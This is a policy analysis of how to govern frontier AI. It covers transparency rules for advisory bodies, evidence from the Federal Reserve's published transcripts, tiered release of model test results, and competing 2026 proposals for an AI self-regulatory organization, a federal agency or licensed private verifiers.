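The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief Eric Schmidt, held no public meetings in its first year, according to *FOIA Cases* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit that had requested the commission's records. EPIC sued in September 2019. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was subject to FOIA, and the commission began releasing past records in January. In June 2020 he ruled that it also had to follow FACA because its members were not federal employees, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Panel Led by Former Google Head Must Meet in Open* (2020) reported.

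EPIC needed both rulings because FOIA and FACA do different things. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2020), Judge McFadden called FOIA "backward looking", since an agency releases existing records only after someone asks for them. FACA also opens future meetings to the public and makes records available without a request.

The commission held its first public plenary meeting on July 20, 2020, almost ten months after EPIC sued. It published its final report the following March, so outsiders could watch only the later part of its work. Nobody has shown that the commission changed its advice because the public was watching.

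In the second case, Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists who disputed mainstream climate research and had them write a report. The group met at least 18 times in secret. The Energy Department published the report on July 29, 2025, the same day the EPA proposed to withdraw its "endangerment finding", the legal basis for many US limits on greenhouse gases.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, and the department disbanded the group. The government argued that the scientists had only met to "exchange facts or information", which FACA's rules allow. Judge William Young rejected this argument in September, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025). The government later stopped contesting the violation, and Young ordered it to hand over the group's records within two weeks (E&E News' *Judge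 orders DOE to release records on climate working group*). The two organizations published the records in January 2026, and on January 30 Young declared that the department had broken the law.

The lawsuit exposed emails that the department had tried to keep secret, and it made the "informal group" excuse harder to use. But by January the report had been out for six months and the EPA had stopped taking public comments on its proposal, so people who wanted to challenge the report in their comments could not use the emails.

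FACA has no penalties, so an agency that breaks it risks little more than an order to release records. In 1994 a federal appeals court went further and barred the Interior Department from using a report on an endangered fish, because the committee that produced it had violated FACA. Courts have rarely done this since. A law creating an AI body could make a ban on using the advice the standard remedy, so that an agency would gain nothing from getting it in secret.

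### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

Open records help outsiders detect capture, but they may also change the advice a body gives. The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write minutes, and members thought staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 most members learned that typed transcripts had survived. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same with all future ones.

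Alan Greenspan, the Federal Reserve chairman, warned Congress that publication would reduce the debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found some support for this. Members became less willing to voice dissent once they knew the public would read their words.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) measures the change. Voting members spoke against Greenspan's proposal 48 times out of 325 (15%) from 1989 to 1992, and 27 times out of 320 (8%) from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes fell from 35 to 13. Policy had not become simpler, since the committee changed interest rates twice as often in the second period.

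Swank and his colleagues suspect that some of the arguments moved to private meetings beforehand. The Federal Reserve's governors, who sit on its board in Washington, could easily attend these, while the presidents of the regional banks usually could not. Spoken dissents fell from 17 to 5 among governors but only from 31 to 22 among presidents. Laurence Meyer, a former governor, described such meetings in his memoir, but he joined in 1996, so his account cannot show that they became more common after 1993. If real debate does move to private meetings, the committee may decide with less information because some members are absent from them.

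In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) studied how FOMC members spoke as well as whether they dissented. They counted words, statements, questions and numbers, and compared what each member talked about using software that groups words into topics. They also separated each meeting's review of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, from the more spontaneous debate over interest rates.

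The table shows what changed in the interest-rate debate. The last column compares a newcomer with a colleague who had 20 more years of experience at the Federal Reserve.

| Measure | Average change after 1993 | Extra change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +30% | No clear difference |
| Separate statements | −16% | −34% |
| Questions | −29% | −52% |
| Numbers cited | +45% | +78% |

The average changes may have other causes. For example, the Federal Reserve began to edit the transcripts lightly after 1993, which may have removed short interruptions. The comparison with newcomers is more reliable because editing should affect everyone's remarks. Newcomers also have more to gain from impressing outsiders, so publication should affect them most.

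In the review of the economy, newcomers covered a wider range of topics and cited more data, which is consistent with more preparation. In the interest-rate debate, they kept to fewer topics and became an estimated 3.5% more likely to go along with Greenspan.

Newcomers used more numbers in the economic review after 1993, but publication may not have been the cause. When Hansen and his colleagues reran the analysis as if publication had begun in October 1990, they found an increase of about the same size, though the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. The same test showed no such increase in the interest-rate debate.

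To weigh better preparation against conformity, the researchers measured how often colleagues later took up the topics a member had raised, using a method adapted from one that search engines use to rank web pages. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2% to 12%, depending on how the researchers compared topics. They concluded that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity. But colleagues can repeat a point that is wrong, and the researchers do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

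*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) estimates how publication affected the quality of members' recommendations, using 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008 and a mathematical model of how members decide. With publication, disagreement with the chair fell by about ten percentage points among governors and four among presidents. The paper still estimates that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, because those who wanted to look competent and impartial held back their personal biases. Publication led to better recommendations than secrecy in recessions, but worse ones in booms. These estimates depend on a model that reduces every recommendation to tighter or looser policy.

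A committee's chair may matter more than its publication rules. In *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, Gardner and Woolley (2017) examined Fed transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership had the greatest effect on how members deliberated.

The results apply best to an AI body's independent members, who would have professional reputations to protect. But if a company's executives can read the transcript, its representative may defend the company's position even after hearing a good argument against it. Conceding a point would be easier in a private discussion.

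The Bank of England has a sensible compromise. Members of its interest-rate committee debate freely on the first day of a meeting and read prepared statements on the second. In 2015 the bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day, but not the first, after eight years. An AI body could likewise let its members argue in private and then have each state a position on the record.

### What to publish, and when

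An AI body can publish its membership and a log of its meetings with companies almost at once. The log should give the date, attendees and subject of every meeting, including calls and dinners. Publishing this takes little work and rarely reveals anything technical. It would also make private meetings held before an official one easier to notice.

Publishing the evidence needs more care, because a company's submission may contain trade secrets. The company should submit a public version with the full one and explain each deletion. Staff should publish that version before the members vote, so that a rival, a university scientist or a safety group can point out mistakes in time.

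The body should publish members' reasons with its recommendation, including the reasons of those who disagree. A vote count alone hides some disagreement. *The FOMC* (Meade 2005) reports, in its corrected figures, that voting members spoke against Greenspan's interest-rate proposals 11.8% of the time from 1989 to 1997, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. A member who accepts most of a recommendation may not want to vote against it. The body should therefore let members publish a short separate opinion however they vote.

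The agency should also have to answer each recommendation in writing. The Transportation Department has 90 days to tell the National Transportation Safety Board whether it will carry out a safety recommendation, and must give its reasons if it will not. Such a duty cannot force an agency to act, as the long dispute over airplane fuel tanks shows, but it makes ignoring good advice more embarrassing. An AI agency should also explain why it accepts a recommendation, since an agency that simply copies an industry-friendly committee is at least as worrying as one that ignores its advisers.

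Delayed transcripts would help researchers study capture by showing who changed a text and what arguments they used, which the other records don't show. But five years is too long to leave a bad testing rule in place, so transcripts cannot replace reasons that the public can read while a rule is still open to change.

### Test results that could help attackers

Publishing an AI model's full test results could help attackers, for example by describing a flaw in software that hospitals still use. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models on the answers, making later scores meaningless.

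Tiered release means giving different audiences different amounts of detail. Suppose a model completes 140 of 200 simulated cyberattacks, compared with 90 for its predecessor. The public could see those two figures, how many attempts the model had and whether its safeguards were switched on. Independent experts with security clearances could read the attack methods and check the scoring. Once companies had fixed the software flaws used in the attacks, the body could release more. Some details about biological weapons might have to stay secret indefinitely.

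The main danger is that a company or an agency will use security as an excuse to hide an embarrassing result. The developer should be able to request deletions, but someone with no responsibility for promoting the AI industry should decide on them by a fixed deadline. The cleared experts should also be free to say publicly whether the summary is fair, even if they can't reveal why. Otherwise outsiders would have to rely on the agency's own assurance.

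### The secret testing framework

The US framework for testing frontier models before release, which the June 2026 executive order called for, contains some information that needs protection and some that probably doesn't. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft. Officials finished the framework around the beginning of August and went over it with companies on August 4, but refused to publish it. The tests and the threshold that determines which models are covered are classified. The Next Web reported that the framework itself is not classified, but an official said that did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

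Secrecy may also weaken a voluntary framework. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that some in the industry feared companies the government had not briefed would not join because they knew too little about the framework.

Secrecy also makes capture harder to rule out. Sources told Mills that the framework covers only closed models, not open ones, which anyone can download. Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favors open models, had met President Trump and the commerce secretary the week before. No public evidence shows that Huang asked for the exclusion, and officials may have wanted to begin with the most capable models, many of which are closed. Publishing a meeting log and the companies' comments on the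 draft would help outsiders judge between these explanations.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the full text on August 7 in its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) and sued on September 1. The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) might not help it get the text, because the act exempts groups whose members advise as individuals. If the companies gave joint advice, a challenger could cite the climate ruling.

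The government could publish much of the framework without giving away its tests:

| Part of the framework | What the public has now | What the government could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for companies and agencies | Leaks and the executive order | The text, without classified passages |
| Test questions and methods | Nothing; classified | A general description, checked by cleared independent experts |
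| Threshold for covering a model | Nothing; classified | The kinds of ability that count, without exact scores |
| "Trusted partners" with early access | No official list | Names, once early access ends |
| Companies' comments on the draft | Nothing | The comments, without trade secrets |
| Test results | No new reports from the testing center | A summary when the model is released, with more detail later |

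Naming the trusted partners after early access ends would let outsiders check whether the developer had favored its customers or investors. Naming them earlier could make them targets for hackers who want an unreleased model.

The government's testing center could publish summaries of test results without a new system by resuming its public reports. Administration officials had told the center to pause those reports while they carried out the June order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

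## Would a self-regulatory organization for frontier AI be trustworthy?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a self-regulatory organization (SRO) for frontier AI, but its reported design gives outsiders little reason to trust it. No government agency would supervise it, and nobody has said how it would enforce its standards. Congress could create a better version by requiring every leading developer to join, giving control of the board to people independent of the industry, and letting a federal agency, rather than the SRO, decide whether to block a model.

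### The proposals of 2026

On July 14, Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on the United States to create a standards body modeled on FINRA. The body would choose benchmarks, and any developer whose model passed certain thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". These developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before release in the US.

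The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safety controls. Hassabis would let developers help design them at first, but he wants the body to build secret tests later so that developers cannot train their models on the answers. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Foreign and open models would face the same rules, while less capable models would be exempt. He told Axios in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating by the end of the year.

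Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have supervised the new body, as Kahn noted. But the SEC's power over FINRA comes from securities law, so an executive order alone probably could not have forced AI developers to join.

The administration circulated a draft order that summer, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Stan (2026) wrote in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Li (李) instead attributed the delay to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic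 to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

Zuckerberg and Huang also sit on the president's science council, so what Li describes could be a case of corrosive capture. But Li's account rests on anonymous sources, and many officials already disliked the idea of regulating AI.

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing such a body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on September 12 for developers to coordinate on testing. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described their plan for a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI", to start by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers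 should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify outside auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how to divide that work with the government's testing center.

Five days later, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the two-page accord, described in Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have four layers of protection:

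- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of independent directors on the company's own board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

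| Proposal | Who writes the standards | Who pays | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Who can overrule the body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | Mostly the industry | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not launch in the US | A federal overseer he does not name |
| Draft executive order | A self-regulatory organization | Not public | Not public | Not public | The SEC, according to Bloomberg |
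| Standards Authority | The authority | Not announced | Outside testers, perhaps with its own staff | No power announced | No government agency |
| White House accord | The six companies | Each company | Company staff and an outside auditor | Each company | No common body exists |

The committee of independent directors offers less protection than its name suggests. Company directors usually count as independent if they are not part of management, but they may still own shares and have a duty to serve the company. Such a director could reasonably want a profitable model released on time.

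Nobody had announced the launch of the Standards Authority by early December 2026. In his October article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Vinh Nguyen predicted that Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, would give the six companies tacit permission to start an organization of their own. Clayton supervised FINRA as chair of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. His task force will consider whether the government needs new legal powers over such a body. The Standards Authority could therefore get a supervisor later, but by then the companies would have written its first rules.

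### The case for a supervised organization

Thomas argues that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models, explaining that it made little sense to bind itself while competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI cut its testing time. He proposes requiring every leading developer to join one organization with binding rules.

Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create an agency to supervise the Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry group, as the official SRO. Developers above a certain size would have to join and pay fees. The SRO would write and enforce the rules, but the agency would have the final say over both.

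Suppose a new model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests before release, and hold the model back if it could not fix the problems they revealed. If the developer released the model without finishing the tests, the SRO could suspend the model and fine the company. If the SRO did nothing, the agency could sue. That power would have helped with Nasdaq's missing odd-eighth quotes, where the self-regulator's main failure was inaction.

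Thomas accepts that companies might capture the SRO, but argues that they already influence policy through private lobbying. In his view, an SRO would replace that lobbying with a formal process that the public can see. However, nothing in the plan would stop companies from lobbying as well, so a developer that lost a vote in the SRO could still take its complaint to the White House.

His board also gives the companies a lot of influence, because each would have a seat alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. With a dozen member companies, the board would need at least 13 independent directors for an independent majority, and several more to keep it when some were absent. It would be easier to give the companies two or three seats in total and let them choose who fills them.

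Congress should also write the independent majority into law. In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on FINRA's board, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). If the SEC agrees, FINRA, which Hassabis took as his model, will no longer have the independent majority he wants for AI.

The other main attraction of an AI SRO is speed. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports one because the technology moves faster than federal rulemaking, although the Examiner had published a call to abolish FINRA a year earlier. However, FINRA's own restricted-firm rules took more than three years. Thomas proposes a legal deadline for the agency to approve major AI rules, and would let minor ones, such as new benchmarks, take effect immediately.

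But a technical change can have major effects. Suppose developers may not release a model that succeeds in more than 20% of simulated attacks. Raising the limit to 30% could decide whether a developer may release its next model. An AI SRO should be free to replace a test that no longer works at once, but any change that makes passing easier should wait for the agency's approval.

### Separating standards from testing

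Nguyen and colleagues propose splitting these jobs into three functions, financed separately and run by different organizations. One group would define "safe" and "tested" without funding from AI companies. Developers would pay for shared testing equipment and software through an engineering group such as MLCommons, which already runs industry benchmarks. Public-interest institutions would do the evaluations. For example, the research organization RAND could supply expertise in classified work, and the Center for Democracy & Technology could examine effects on privacy and civil rights.

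Having separate bodies build the testing tools, set the standards and carry out the evaluations would make capture harder, because a company that influenced the tools would not also control the pass mark or the evaluator's verdict. The bodies could also check one another's work. For example, evaluators would have reason to complain if the standard setters wrote a rule without a way to measure compliance.

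The weak point is funding for standards. Congress might not provide it, and much private funding for AI safety comes from early investors in AI companies. Industry money may be acceptable if the companies don't control it. The law could require developers to pay fees into a public fund, fix the amounts for several years, and have independent officials choose who receives grants. The pollution audit reform in Gujarat used a central fund of this kind.

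Splitting the work also creates delay and duplication. Thomas makes this objection to a different plan, in which a government expert group sets targets and private auditors test whether companies meet them. He argues that the group would have to build and run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results are valid. The same could happen here, but some duplication is worthwhile because a regulator without its own tests could become as dependent on others as Medicare is on its committee of doctors.

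Nguyen and colleagues also warn that nobody yet knows how to certify a frontier model reliably. A model may change between tests, and benchmarks stop being informative once most models do well on them. They therefore propose certifying a developer's safety process and continuous monitoring, rather than a single model on a single day, and labeling early results provisional. But relying on process alone is risky. Under Responsible Care, chemical companies could follow the program's management practices without cutting pollution faster. An AI body should inspect the process but still check whether models behave dangerously.

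### From voluntary to compulsory

Hassabis would make his tests compulsory once they were "effective and robust", but he does not say who would decide that or by when. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the EU's code, saw the practical case for starting voluntarily but called for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Bengio also wants independent auditors to check whether companies meet the standards.

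Without a set date, companies that disliked the tests could keep pointing out flaws. There would always be some, because the tests have to change as models improve. The companies would also have most of the information needed to show that a test worked, and little reason to hurry.

But a fixed date for compulsory tests could lock in bad ones. Congress could reduce this problem by making some duties compulsory before others. Developers' duty to report serious incidents could start immediately, and their duty to give evaluators access to new models could start within a year. The government could wait longer before requiring a particular test score for release. Access and incident reports would be useful even if the first tests were poor.

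Such a schedule should take effect automatically unless Congress votes to delay it. Otherwise the industry could keep the system voluntary by preventing a vote.

### How much power can a private body have?

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) that can keep a model off the market has something close to government power. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for the whole industry. Four years later, it upheld a revised system in which coal producers proposed prices and a government commission approved or changed them. Under these rulings, private companies may help regulate their industry only if a public official has the final say.

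Recent cases have tested how early that official must step in. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion could have put Alpine out of business before that review, and the court found that the law probably did not allow a private body to make that decision alone. The ruling was preliminary and left most of FINRA's powers in place.

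Horse racing raised a similar problem. In 2020 Congress created the private Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. An appeals court held the arrangement unconstitutional in 2022 because the commission could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave it that power within weeks. The same court then accepted the rulemaking but objected in 2024 that the authority had too much independence in enforcement. Two other appeals courts upheld the law, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told all three courts to reconsider.

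The Cato Institute (2026) argues from these cases that a private AI regulator with little supervision may have more power than the Constitution allows, but that approvals and appeals could make a closely supervised one as slow as the government agency it was supposed to improve on.

The dilemma is less severe if Congress treats each regulatory job separately. As the Cato Institute notes, writing rules, auditing, investigating, judging cases and punishing companies do not all raise the same constitutional concerns. A private body can quickly design a test or inspect a developer's records without deciding anyone's legal rights. It could then send the results to a federal agency, which would decide whether to block the model.

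Letting a developer release a dangerous model during an appeal is riskier than letting a broker stay in business during one. Some of the broker's customers may lose money, but the harm from the model may be impossible to undo, especially if anyone can download it. Congress should therefore let the agency order a short hold as soon as a model fails, with a hearing for the developer within days and a quick appeal to a court.

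These limits apply mainly to private bodies with legal power over others. The Standards Authority would have no such power, since membership would be voluntary. It would therefore avoid most constitutional problems, but it would also have trouble restraining a developer that ignored it.

### Six members instead of 3,000

FINRA supervises more than 3,000 firms, while the accord has six signatories and the Standards Authority has three founders. Thomas sees advantages in such small numbers, because inspectors could know every company well and it would be harder for a dishonest one to go unnoticed, as Bernie Madoff did among thousands of brokers and dealers.

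But an organization with few members can make fewer comparisons. FINRA can find risky brokerage firms by comparing each with many others of the same size. With only six developers to compare, an inspector could not easily tell whether a company with an unusual number of incidents was careless, had more users or reported incidents more honestly. Outside researchers would have the same difficulty. Egan and colleagues needed about 5,000 disputes to measure bias among FINRA's arbitrators.

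Each member would also be harder to punish. FINRA can expel a small broker without disturbing the market, but suspending a leading AI model could disrupt millions of users, including hospitals and government agencies. Dependence on members' fees would further discourage punishment. If six members paid equal shares of a voluntary body's budget, one could remove nearly 17% of it by leaving. The average FINRA member, which is required to belong, pays about 0.03% of FINRA's budget.

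A small group can also collude more easily. Suppose six AI companies secretly agree on high prices and together earn an extra $6 billion a year, or $1 billion each. One that undercut the others might take the whole $6 billion for a year, after which the agreement would collapse. It would gain $5 billion now and lose $1 billion in every later year. Keeping the agreement is the better choice unless the company could earn more than 20% a year on the $5 billion. In general, a company in a group of *n* will keep such an agreement if

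r ≤ 1/(n − 1),

where r is the annual return it could earn elsewhere. For 3,000 companies, the limit is only about 0.03%, so almost any of them would cheat. This simple model assumes equal shares and quick detection, but it shows why a regular meeting of six rivals deserves more suspicion than a meeting of thousands.

A small number of companies also helps safety, because it makes an agreement to test models carefully easier to keep, as long as each company can see whether the others are complying. Outsiders need to be able to tell a safety agreement from a cartel, and open records and independent members would help them do so.

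Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian developer outside the group, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Cohere competes with these companies, but its complaint deserves an answer. Li reported that Meta and many developers of open models would probably not take part in the Standards Authority's first evaluations but could come under its standards later, in which case they might face rules that three competitors had written.

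Thomas thinks compliance would not be much of a barrier, because building a frontier model already costs billions of dollars. That is true for the first company to reach a given level of ability, but the cost of matching that level falls over time. If the required tests cost $20 million, they would add 0.4% to the cost of a $5 billion model but 20% to that of a $100 million model that matched it two years later.

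Hassabis would reduce this burden by updating the benchmarks that define a frontier model, so that less capable models eventually became exempt. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safe because newer models can do more. The thresholds for dangerous abilities should stay fixed, and the body should pay for small developers' tests.

Rules can also favor one business model. A duty to fix flaws after release is easy to meet for a company that runs its model on its own servers, but nearly impossible for a developer whose model thousands of people have downloaded. Such a rule may still have a good safety reason, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. The organization should have to publish that reason and compare the rule with alternatives, such as stricter tests before release.

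Nvidia, Hugging Face and other supporters of open models have already started a separate group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. In August, it proposed a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, and invited public comments on the draft, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Two groups can expose weaknesses in each other's standards, but if companies can choose between them, each group has a reason to be lenient.

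### The risk of antitrust lawsuits

Companies that agree on standards can break antitrust law if they use them to exclude a competitor. In the early 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit who feared competition from plastic pipe brought 230 people into a private association to vote against allowing plastic in its model electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that their campaign was not immune from antitrust law, even though many governments routinely adopted the code.

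The Standards Authority could face a similar claim if its members set a test that kept out open models without good evidence. The White House accord would not protect against such a claim, because a president cannot suspend antitrust law by signing an accord. Companies would need legal protection even more if they agreed to slow development together, since an agreement among competitors to limit production is normally illegal.

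Thomas considers protection from antitrust suits one of the main benefits of an SRO that Congress creates. This protection would let rival companies agree on safety rules without fear of a lawsuit, but it can also cover agreements that harm the public. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had power to supervise them.

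An exemption for AI should therefore be narrow. It could cover safety tests, incident reports and a temporary slowdown that the supervising agency has publicly approved. It should not cover prices, customers or rules about who may buy computing power.

### Federal agencies and private verifiers

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a federal agency instead of an SRO. It would resemble the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and could block an AI model from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Such an agency would avoid the constitutional problem and give the companies no vote. But the bill Anthropic drafted in the fall would have let the government block a model only in a narrow set of emergencies, which is a weaker power than Amodei's FAA comparison suggested.

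A public agency would still involve the industry in the process. The FAA lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on new airplanes. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a House committee found that this arrangement had created conflicts of interest. A public agency for AI would also need much more money and staff than the government's testing center has, and protection from a White House that wanted to hide the agency's findings.

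Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposes a federal regulator that would draw on industry practice, government analysis and independent research. In an emergency, the government could act beyond its existing standards, but a court would promptly review the action. The system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. The standards could never fall below a level the regulator had already set, which would prevent companies from weakening them over time. But this rule could make the regulator keep an expensive test after researchers found that it measured nothing useful. A better rule would let the regulator drop a test if independent experts publicly agreed that another test protected people equally well.

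The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. Governments would set the results they wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The plan could produce more innovation than a single SRO, but a developer might hire the most lenient regulator, much as bond issuers could choose generous rating agencies. Governments would need to check the results closely and cancel the licenses of regulators that missed serious dangers.

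California's SB 813 would use a similar structure. As Thomas described the bill in April 2026, a state commission would set standards and license independent verification organizations. An AI company that passed their checks would get some protection from lawsuits. Thomas objects that companies would have no direct role in writing the standards, so the commission would lack their knowledge. That seems fixable, because the commission could question company experts without giving them a vote.

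The bigger problem is that participation would be voluntary, so a developer could seek verification for a safe model and skip it for a risky one. If the developer could also choose and pay its verifier, it would have the same influence over the verifier that plants in Gujarat had over the pollution auditors they hired. A lenient verifier could expose the public to an unsafe model, and the model's verified status might make it harder for people it harmed to sue.

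### How the designs compare

The table compares these designs on the safeguards that the evidence from other industries supports. Several entries are uncertain because the proposals leave out important details.

| Design | Seats | Money | Conflicts of interest | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Good: independent majority | Weak: mostly industry money, with no rule on who controls it | No rules proposed | No rules proposed |
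| Standards Authority | Not announced | Not announced | No rules announced | Weak: no public draft |
| White House accord | Weak: companies set standards together | Weak: each company pays for its own audit | Mixed: the auditor must be independent | Weak: reports go to the company's board |
| Thomas's supervised SRO | Mixed: independent directors, but every company has a seat | Fair: compulsory fees | Weak: company staff help write audit rules | Good: public comment on major rules |
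| Nguyen and colleagues' separate bodies | Good: seats for allies and public interest groups | Good, if neutral money is available | Good: rules to limit moves into industry | Fair: different detail for different audiences |
| Amodei's federal agency | Good: companies would have no vote | Depends on Congress | Good: federal ethics law | Mixed: public records law, but political pressure |
| California's SB 813 | Good: companies do not write the standards | Weak if developers choose and pay verifiers | Depends on the license | Depends on the license |

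The Standards Authority's choice of leaders will be an early sign of how independent it is. According to Li, the planners have considered Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who leads the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Li reported that the planners had not yet approached some candidates.

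Barnes and Christiano have expertise that the authority would badly need. But Barnes's organization, METR, depends on developers for access to models, and Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. Christiano should leave that board before taking part in decisions about OpenAI or its rivals. METR should have guaranteed access to models, whatever advice Barnes gives.

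The three founders could fix much of the design without waiting for Congress. They could publish a draft charter for comment and give independent members a majority on the board. They could pay several years' fees in advance into a fund they do not control, and let the authority's staff assign evaluators to models. Each founder could agree by contract to give the government any test result that crosses an agreed danger threshold.

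A developer could still refuse to join, or leave when its contract ended. Only a law could prevent this, and it would also have to cover foreign developers that want to sell in the US. Kahn points out that even such a law would not cover a model that a foreign government built for its own military, so an SRO could regulate the American market but would not replace agreements between governments.
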